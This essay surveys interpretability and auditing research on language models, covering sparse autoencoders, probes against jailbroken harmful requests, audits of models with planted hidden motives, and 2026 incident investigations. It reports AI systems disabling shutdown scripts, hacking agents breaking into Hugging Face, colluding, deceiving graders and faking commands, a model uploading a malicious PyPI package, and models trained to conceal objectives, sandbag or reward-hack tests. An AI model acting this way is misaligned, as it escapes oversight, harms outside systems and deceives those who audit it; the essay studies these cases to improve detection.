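Interpretability research began with the hope that single neurons would stand for single concepts. A neuron is a unit in a network layer that computes one number. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), recalls that this worked fairly well for early image models. Researchers found a neuron that detected cars, and showed that it responded when wheel detectors were active below the body of the car. When Anthropic's founders turned to language models in 2021, they found that most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas.

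The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across several of them. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts:

recipes = (1, 0)
lawsuits = (−0.5, 0.87)
birds = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer checks for a concept by multiplying the activation by that concept's direction, adding up the results and treating a negative total as zero. A text about recipes gives the activation (1, 0), which scores 1 for recipes and zero for the others, so the later layer reads it correctly. The first neuron changes for all three concepts, though, so nobody could label it by looking at it alone. A text about lawsuits and birds gives (−1, 0), which scores 0.5 for each of those two. If all three concepts appear at once, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The scheme works only because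 most concepts are absent from most texts.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate these overlapping directions. Anthropic used them to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

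A different obstacle is that several explanations can fit the same behaviour. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model may answer "Austin" by first working out that Dallas is in Texas. Amodei describes researchers tracing those steps in a model. But a model could also have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin, or could use both routes together. Let p be the signal from the reasoning and q the signal from memory, both equal to 1, and suppose that

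answer = max(p, q)

Suppose a model outputs 1 as long as at least one of two parts, p and q, is working. Removing either part alone leaves the output at 1, so a researcher who removes one part at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would change the output. Testing pairs would solve this example, but a network with 10,000 relevant parts has almost 50 million pairs. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) mentions a related problem called self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for parts that researchers have removed.

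It can be just as hard to choose between explanations of a model's motives. In an experiment described by the DeepMind team, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through mathematics problems and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. The model could disable the shutdown script, and it sometimes did so even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. After reading the chain of thought, the researchers concluded that Gemini was confused by instructions it could not jointly satisfy, finishing the problems and letting itself be shut down, and was not trying to preserve itself, as its behavior suggested. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. They explained the behavior without examining any activations, which would have taken substantial resources in so large a model.

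Explanations also leave things out. The DeepMind team sees no sign that the errors in sparse autoencoders' reconstructions are going away. Even a small error can matter, because the training loss depends on how large and frequent a pattern is, not on how important it is. An autoencoder that ignored a pattern occurring once in a million tokens would score almost as well, even if that pattern triggered sabotage. What the autoencoder does keep may be distorted. For instance, a feature for cities may fail to respond to Paris because a separate Paris feature responds instead, so the label "cities" could mislead someone who relied on it.

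Finally, researchers usually have nothing to check an explanation against. Jonas and Kording could judge their results because engineers had designed the chip they studied, so how it worked was already known. Nobody has a list of the concepts in a language model, and it isn't clear that a single correct list exists. Researchers can plant a behaviour in a model and then try to find it, but this only partly solves the problem.

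### A simple probe against a sparse autoencoder

Without a list of true concepts, one way to judge a tool is to give it a task whose results people can score. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders this way, using them to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small public model. They expected the autoencoder to help most on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe uses every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between its harmful and harmless examples. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to do so.

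To make the task difficult, the researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and turned others into innocent ones, for example by asking only how many words the harmful text contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and kept 1,014 similar ones for validation. A further, unfamiliar set of 3,850 examples came from different collections. The training prompts included four jailbreaks, and the unfamiliar set had two others. Some of its innocent prompts asked the model to repeat the text in capitals or find synonyms for its main words, instead of asking for a word count.

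The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used the single best feature from the autoencoder could not fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

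Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. It performed significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original activations, so the reconstructions had lost some of the information about harmful intent that was available in the model. Somebody who studied the model only through the autoencoder would have had no warning that this information was missing.

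The autoencoder's features did help Smith and colleagues notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before comparing the methods, which slightly favoured the ordinary probe because it might otherwise have learned to detect brackets. They thought they could probably have found the problem by other means with more time.

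Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that probes built on autoencoder features occasionally beat simple methods on individual datasets. But adding these probes to a collection of simple methods did not consistently improve results, and simple methods spotted flaws in the data about as well as the autoencoder probes did.

These comparisons favour probes, because the researchers knew in advance what to look for and had labelled examples of it. Autoencoders may still be useful when nobody knows what is wrong with a model, and Smith and colleagues kept them for that purpose. But they stopped hoping that a little more work would make models easy to understand, and their team moved most of its effort elsewhere.

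### Researchers lower their aims

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei was much more hopeful than the DeepMind researchers. He wanted a "brain scan" for AI that would be likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix the problems, and scan it again. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and he set a goal for Anthropic to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

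He also thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so by his estimate the scan might come several years too late. With 2027 less than a month away, Anthropic's goal looks distant. In the company's test this year, auditors using a natural language autoencoder still missed a planted motive at least 85 per cent of the time.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied to this kind of optimism in May 2025. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make advanced AI reliably safe. The reasoning is that a clever enough model can fake good behaviour, but would find it much harder to fake its own thoughts. Nanda agreed that models could fake good behaviour, but thought interpretability couldn't meet the standard people were setting for behavioural tests either. Superposition and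 the errors in existing tools, he argued, would rule out very confident conclusions even if no model tried to hide anything.

Nanda used "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. He did not expect any current approach, whether it examined a model's internals or its behaviour, to provide this for systems far more intelligent than people. He also said he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99 per cent confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models.

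Nanda still wanted developers to use interpretability, as part of a portfolio of imperfect defences. A method that examines activations may catch problems that behavioural tests miss, and it can strengthen those tests, for instance by suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of dangerous models and an internal test misses 50 per cent. If their failures are independent, only 10 per cent of dangerous models pass both. If every dangerous model that passes the behavioural tests also passes the internal one, 20 per cent pass both. Ten independent tests that each miss 50 per cent would together miss only about 0.1 per cent (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001), but nobody has ten methods that fail for unrelated reasons.

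Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". Nanda's whole team at Google DeepMind had changed direction by December 2025. The researchers said that attempts to reverse-engineer networks completely, including the team's own attempts, had been disappointing. They also said that most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now mattered, which involved large models using tools and reasoning at length. They would now choose practical tasks relevant to safety, try the simplest method first, and judge every method by whether it helped with those tasks.

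The DeepMind team's main example was Anthropic's suppression of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sparse autoencoders had received years of work, but the team said that a direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked best. Nobody needed to understand much about Sonnet 4.5's internals for the experiment to be useful. The team also wrote that it no longer thinks white-box methods are inherently more rigorous than black-box ones. It now thinks rigour comes from forming hypotheses carefully and trying to disprove them, which people can do with either kind of access.

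This weakens the strongest form of the white-box argument, but much of the argument still holds. A researcher with white-box access can run every black-box test, as well as experiments that are impossible without that access. But the extra evidence can mislead, so a finding about a model's internals doesn't automatically deserve more weight than a finding about its behaviour.

Anthropic has made a similar change. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the company's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Another is the growing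 need to investigate what models were "thinking" when they acted in real incidents, including attacks by AI models on outside computer systems.

These are mostly reasons why partial tools have become urgent. They don't imply that full understanding is impossible, and the DeepMind team said it could not rule out success with more time and investment. But two of the groups with the best access to advanced models have stopped making full understanding their main goal, which counts against any forecast that depends on achieving it soon.

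Anthropic can read every weight and activation in Claude, but when it published Claude's constitution in January 2026, it did not consider this enough to verify Claude's motives. Anthropic asks Claude there not to undermine human oversight, even if Claude believes that doing so would be right. It reasons that the costs of AIs going rogue, for good or ill, are too high given people's current ability to understand and verify AI motivation, reasoning and behavior. It adds that it is very far from confident that Claude would go rogue only when this was truly ethical. This position reflects current ability, and Anthropic expects to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows.

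### The case that neurons are legible

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had given up on single neurons too early. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* re-examines the evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to produce. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both.

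In another well-known case, Cammarata and a colleague found a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of neurons that detect dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and that as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit like it.

He also trained improved versions of the same image model, InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had made sense to researchers. After he made some ordinary changes to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the neurons in the small ones covered broader categories, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had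 several for different kinds of car. This counts against the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, because the small versions should then have been the most confusing.

The results for language models matter more for verification. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons, even by its most generous measure. He has since used newer tools to study Qwen3-32B, a public Chinese model. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated jobs developed one job from another. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't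 contain "iy".

Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A researcher could count this as one job or, by a stricter standard, several.

Goodfire's more technical follow-up to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that when a neuron will fire can be predicted from a short description written by AI agents. It also found that a few strong activations account for most of the neurons' effect on the model's output. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that deleting the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent.

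Some support comes from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks as part of a fellowship at Anthropic. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. These are good results for a tool that needs no extra training or labels.

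Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Even a partial understanding of the model helped detect this difference, which an examiner who only asked the model questions could easily have missed.

Cammarata's essay drew both enthusiasm and sharp criticism. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Another critic, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings.

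Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because Cammarata estimates how many neurons have a recognisable job, while Hilton is concerned with how much of the model's computation people can explain. Every transistor in the MOS 6502 has a clear job, switching on or off, but Jonas and Kording could not get from the transistors to an explanation of the chip. Neurons with meanings like "boats" are a far better starting point than switches, but an auditor still needs to know how thousands of these neurons combine to produce a decision.

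Small errors in describing neurons also add up. Suppose a decision depends on a chain of 20 neurons, and each neuron's description has a 97 per cent chance of being right in that case. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 54 per cent (0.97²⁰). At 90 per cent each, it is about 12 per cent. The network may reach the same result by several routes, so one mistake need not ruin an explanation, but high scores for descriptions of single neurons don't guarantee a reliable account of the whole decision.

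The unexplained remainder is also large in absolute terms, since 2 per cent of Qwen3-32B's about 1.6 million neurons is more than 30,000. There is no evidence that dangerous aims are concentrated in those neurons. A harmful plan could just as well combine familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way, and an auditor who had read every label would still have to notice the combination.

testingthewaters questions how far the findings carry over. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on models whose architecture is secret, though testingthewaters expects at least some of them to. The post also recalls that researchers took up this work partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations outside a model's training. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail on a strange prompt, and an auditor looking for a hidden aim cares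 most about strange prompts.

### Immature methods and lasting limits

Several of these obstacles seem to exist because the field is young. Smith and colleagues pointed to a fairly small change in autoencoder training that had substantially reduced the problem of one feature taking over cases from another. If Cammarata is right, researchers spent years on a difficulty that came largely from poor tools and one awkward image model. In that case, disappointing results from 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence about what will be possible in 2030.

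Other obstacles may never go away. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, about as much as the text of 140,000 long novels. Developers can often compress a model to a quarter of its size with little loss, but that is still 35,000 novels. If much of what the model has learned is separate facts and rules of thumb, a complete explanation could not be much shorter, and no person could read it. Smith and colleagues also doubted whether a model has a single true set of concepts. If it doesn't, researchers will have to choose between several partial descriptions, however good their tools become.

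An auditor doesn't need a complete explanation of a model, because most of the facts and rules in it have nothing to do with whether it is dangerous. An aim that shapes many of the model's decisions should leave many traces. An aim that matters only in rare circumstances is harder to find, because a summary of the model is most likely to omit that kind of detail.

One proposal is to run only the part of a model that people understand and throw the rest away. If people understood 99.9 per cent of a model, the discarded remainder could do no harm, and the understood part might be nearly as useful as the whole. Nanda was doubtful. A reconstruction built from labelled features also contains exact numerical values that the labels don't describe, and these could carry information that nobody has noticed. Many small rules could also produce something unexpected together, even if each makes sense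 on its own.

Automated research could at least remove the shortage of labour. A person who spent ten minutes on each neuron in Qwen3-32B would need more than 130 working years, but thousands of AI agents could work in parallel. Agents already wrote the neuron descriptions for Tigges and colleagues, and Cammarata wants to run experiments on a similar scale. Nanda made an explicit exception for this possibility. He did not feel able to predict what vast numbers of AI researchers would discover, and thought such researchers might well exist before AI far surpasses people.

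More labour doesn't by itself give people a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. They can check a description of a neuron by using it to predict the neuron's activity on new text, and they can check a claim about its effects by editing that activity. AI agents can easily do both and leave a record so that others can repeat the tests. Claims about a model's aims are much harder to check, and agents could produce thousands of plausible accounts without anyone knowing which is correct. The agents might also share the faults of the model they are studying, particularly if the same company trained both.

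It would be sensible to have agents from different developers examine the same model separately, and to include models with planted aims to measure how often the agents are wrong. The planted aims would have to be varied and well hidden, or the agents might learn to recognise them. Automation will also help developers build stronger models, which may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. It will close the gap only if it improves methods for checking explanations faster than it makes models harder to explain.

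## Whether internal access helps auditors find hidden behaviour

Researchers can measure how good an auditor is by having one team train a model to behave in some unwanted way and to deny it. Another team, or an AI agent, then investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is. Repeating this with different tools shows how much each tool helps, and whether an auditor who can read the model's activations does better than one who can only send it prompts.

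### Four teams and one hidden motive

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic held a contest of this kind between four teams of researchers. They had trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score models' answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the teams had access to the model's weights and training data. All three discovered the hidden objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and did not discover the objective.

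The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't establish which of them mattered. The data was probably a large advantage, because Marks and colleagues had planted the motive partly by training the model on documents about the flaws, and a team that found those documents could read much of the answer in plain English. Without the training data, Anthropic's AI auditor usually missed a motive of this kind even with a natural language autoencoder, although an AI agent is hardly comparable to a team of experts. Developers have both the weights and the data, but people who download a public model usually get only the weights.

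### Auditing 56 models

A contest between people is hard to repeat because auditors who have learned the answer can't take part again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time, and gave it 56 models to investigate. All the models in its main results are versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The 14 hidden behaviours include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

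The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned it from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant behaved that way, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 documents describing tests in which the model had supposedly shown the behaviour. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder version used answers rewritten to leave out the confessions, and the stricter version also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

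The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in all but one condition it had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

This scoring is generous, because an auditor who gave a developer ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, would cause a lot of unnecessary work. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, and the auditor knew it, so the success rates don't show how often the same auditor would report hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

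With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The three most successful tools all work without access to activations:

- Prefilling means writing the first few words of the model's answer, such as the start of a confession, and letting the model continue.
- User sampling means having the model write the user's next message instead of its own. A model trained on conversations with a certain kind of user may then produce that kind of user.
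- Text completion means dropping the chat format and having the model continue a piece of raw text, as if it were finishing a web page.

Text completion, user sampling and prefilling hardly helped when the auditor had to think of every prompt itself. When a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers together, success rose to 58.0 per cent with text completion, 53.2 per cent with user sampling and 51.6 per cent with prefilling. Sheshadri and colleagues class these as black-box tools, but they require more control over the input than ordinary chatbot customers have. A company can sell access to a model without letting customers write the start of its answers or switch off the chat format.

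The auditor also tried five tools that use the model's internals. Two were forms of steering, one of them meant to make the model more honest. The other three were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words they make most likely, and activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table compares the average success rate for these five tools with the rate for chat alone.

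| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of the internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Documents | Stricter | Fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Roughly flat, at about 34% |
| Conversations | Stricter | Fell by 3.8 points |

Averaged over the four equal-sized groups, the internal tools changed success by less than half a point. Honesty steering pulled that average down by lowering success to 22.3 per cent, because models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have and sent the auditor after false leads. The other four tools must have averaged about 38 or 39 per cent, slightly better than chat alone but far below the best black-box tools.

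How well the black-box tools worked depended on how the model had been trained. Text completion found the hidden behaviour more than 80 per cent of the time in models that had learned from documents, presumably because a model trained on documents about its behaviour readily writes more of them. In models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no black-box or white-box tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve tools made the auditor do worse. If a dangerous future model resembles these models, none of the tools would help much.

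### Evidence that the auditor did not use

Some internal tools produced useful evidence that the auditor didn't follow up on. One group of models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that did nothing except pass the specific tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which were a relevant clue. But the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for this kind of cheating.

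In other cases the internal evidence made a clear difference. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. On the version that had learned from documents and had the milder training, the auditor found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. Two of the black-box tools each found it in 15. None of the internal tools helped with the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers. User sampling found that behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another, because it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

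A stronger auditor might learn more from the same internal evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool presents its results will matter less as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the models a developer would use for an audit today. But better agents would also write better prompts, so they might not narrow the gap between the two kinds of tool.

Conversation also doesn't reveal some hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 contest by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. A model can conceal an ability by not using it, and an auditor who sees only its answers may be unable to tell it from a model that lacks the ability.

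### When a model explains itself falsely

Internal tools add little when a model will truthfully explain its own behaviour. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* by controlling whether models told the truth about themselves. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by secret rules, each based on up to four of ten facts in the prompt. In one illustration, a model agrees to break a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

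A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason. Another third learned to give a false reason that named only irrelevant facts, such as the user's trust score. The rest learned to make the decisions but not to explain them. An AI auditor saw ten randomly chosen decisions from a model and had to work out the rule and predict the model's other decisions. Some auditors also saw the model's explanation or the output of one internal tool for the same ten prompts.

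The table shows the percentage of decisions the auditors predicted correctly. Pure guessing would give about 50 per cent, and most averages have a margin of error of about two percentage points.

| What the auditor saw | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and the model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
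| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and ordinary gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models told the truth, asking them worked best. When they lied or said nothing, gradient methods worked best, by a few points. One of these, relevance patching, is a refined way of using gradients to estimate how much each part of the prompt contributed to a decision. The other internal tools did not reliably help, including circuit tracing, which tries to map the chain of features leading to an answer.

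The researchers attribute the difference to what each tool measures. Whether a fact belonged to the secret rule accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation in the relevance-patching scores, but about 2 per cent or less for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders. The logit lens scores mostly reflected which fact was being examined, whether or not the model used it. Gradients, which Belrose and Pope valued as a way to change a model, were the best tool for interpreting the model in this study.

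Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let I be the information that the tool's output carries about the model's answer to a new question, beyond what the auditor can already get from the ten decisions, the explanation and the question itself. Then, for the best possible auditor,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

where I is in nats, a unit in which the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69. A tool that adds 0.005 nats can therefore raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, and a tool that only repeats what the model has already said adds nothing. Someone who tests an internal tool on a model that readily confesses may give the tool credit for information that a simple question would have produced.

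The design of the experiment limits what it shows about real audits. The auditors saw ten random decisions and couldn't ask about others. A real investigator would switch logging on, change nothing else and see whether the decision changed, as one can with a hiring algorithm. This would expose many of these rules quickly without internal access. The advantage of relevance patching was largest, at about ten points, when the auditor saw only three decisions. It may therefore be most useful for behaviour that prompts rarely trigger, where even a million questions would produce few examples.

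### Whether planted behaviours are realistic

Airport inspectors hide imitation weapons in luggage to find out how many the screeners miss. The miss rate is informative about similar weapons, but less so about something nobody thought to imitate. Tests on models with planted behaviours have the same limitation. These models may also differ from naturally flawed ones in ways that make an audit easier or harder.

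The usual worry about testing auditors on models deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour is that the behaviour is too easy to find, as may have happened with the sleeper agents. Julian Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model on a narrow set of examples leaves traces in its activations, and that fairly simple tools can use those traces to reveal what the examples were about. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their own models easier to audit than naturally flawed ones.

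Training can also damage a model and make it harder to interpret. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the *Pando* models (a "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour). On a standard test of conversation, these models scored 86 per cent as high as the original Gemma. Their written reasoning was also noticeably odd, and another AI could often distinguish it from the original's. One model gave no explanation when asked to explain a decision.

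Wang and colleagues then retrained the 80 models to follow the same secret rules by a gentler method, which shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. The models regained much of the general ability they had lost. The logit lens also tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the models that recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some of the failures in *Pando* came from damaged models as well as weak tools.

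They also trained a set of medical models with more realistic faults. Some were too quick to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, some chose more aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose lower doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated 163 versions, and a judge scored its conclusions from 1 to 5. All three internal tools they tried improved the score for the racial bias, but steering the model towards honesty lowered the score for the age bias by 0.21. An auditor who didn't know which fault to expect couldn't have predicted whether steering would help.

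How often the models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning best predicted how well an auditor did without internal tools (correlation 0.79). This fits the *Pando* results, since a model that gives its real reasons is easy to audit by reading them.

Zhong and colleagues defend these models by arguing that a tool's failure in an easy, artificial setting is still informative, because a tool that can't recover a simple rule from a small model is unlikely to cope with something subtler. This is reasonable if the artificial setting is easier in every way that matters, but the damage Wang and colleagues found shows that it may not be. Sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary text are also poorly suited to finding a newly invented rule. They might do better with a motive such as revenge, which is common in such text.

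Sheshadri and colleagues respond by testing every tool on several kinds of model, because nobody knows which kind most resembles a dangerous future system. Their results support this approach. If they had built only the models that learned from documents and had the milder training, they would have concluded that internal tools help auditors in general.

Wang and colleagues would instead measure how realistic each model is before anyone uses it to judge a tool. They propose checking that it keeps its general knowledge and conversational ability, that its reasoning resembles the original model's, and that its activations don't give the behaviour away. They also suggest moving the trained weights part of the way back towards the original:

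new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

In one of the medical models, setting q to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before while making the model more like the original in other respects. The paper warns that developers could train models to do well on these checks without making them more realistic. Resemblance to the original model is also a questionable standard, because in a real case the behaviour would have developed along with the rest of the model.

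Planted behaviours are most useful for showing that a tool misses things. If a tool usually misses a planted motive, a developer who relies on it needs a good reason to expect better results elsewhere. Finding a planted motive is weaker evidence that the tool works, because it may be detecting traces of the planting. The natural language autoencoder's success with Claude's unexpected answers in Russian is valuable partly because nobody had planted that behaviour.

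### The break-in at Hugging Face

Serious incidents in 2026 let investigators examine behaviour that nobody had planted. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages and worked together to cheat on the test.

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their main sources of data were more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. In its own technical report, OpenAI describes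 reviewing the models' tests and training runs, including written reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of runs. Neither description of the evidence mentions reading the models' activations.

METR could not have taken such readings from the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had shut that model down and put its weights in restricted storage, and it told METR that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that the investigators couldn't question the model or replay its decisions. They had to work from records, as they would if a human suspect refused to talk. Because OpenAI kept the weights, someone could still examine them later.

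Investigators learned a great deal from the records because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. METR concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and that they knew the attack was outside their task. OpenAI also found that the models' reasoning was highly explicit about trying to deceive the automatic graders. Investigators may therefore not have needed to read the models' internals to establish the main facts.

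However, the agents had also tried to falsify the record. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command while a hidden process ran another. The fakes that METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out having missed better fakes.

Three people could not read all the material, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Those agents made mistakes and sometimes described malicious actions too charitably. METR noticed no lies but was not confident it would have detected them. Running a lie-detecting probe on the analysing agents would have been a natural use of white-box access.

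### Replaying an incident

Anthropic still had running copies of its models when it investigated four break-ins they had carried out, and the assessment it published in September included readings of the models' internals. In each case, Claude was doing a hacking exercise that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a setup mistake had left it connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Throughout its written reasoning, it kept describing the internet as a simulation.

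In July, Anthropic took the Claude models' statements about their beliefs largely at face value and reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. Anthropic now thinks it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on those statements.

Several experiments changed its view. The researchers showed each piece of evidence that Mythos 5 had seen, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged that 79 per cent of the evidence came from a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1 per cent of its actions during the incident. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about its situation stopped it from doing so, or at least from writing it down.

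The researchers also replayed the run from particular moments after changing what the model had just seen. Shortly before the model committed to the PyPI plan, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it mentioned this possibility from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays with or without the stronger signs. Only a line stating outright that the server was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading by the original route, and in 22 per cent of those replays it then looked for a simulated way to upload.

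The internal readings gave similar but much less conclusive evidence. Mythos 5 referred explicitly to a simulation in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these (19 per cent), the natural language autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. These descriptions often contain invented details, so the 19 per cent is weaker evidence without a known false-alarm rate to compare it with. According to a separate tool, activations associated with words like "perhaps" were slightly more common where the model called its surroundings simulated (11.6 per cent of tokens, against 8.2 per cent in comparable text).

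A second model, which Anthropic used only for research, provided a better comparison. This model often said it would not continue if it knew its target was real, and then continued anyway. The tool's descriptions repeatedly referred to the model making excuses in only 10 of 210 such answers, or about 5 per cent of the cases where one might expect them. The researchers found no reliable sign of excuses in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

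Anthropic calls the internal evidence weakly suggestive, and says that in practice it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking seems odd, since the mistake in July came from trusting written reasoning. The replays seem more convincing than either kind of evidence, because they show what the model does when the facts change. They also require little or no understanding of the model's internals, and someone with only the saved transcript and the ability to run the model from any point in it could do most of them.

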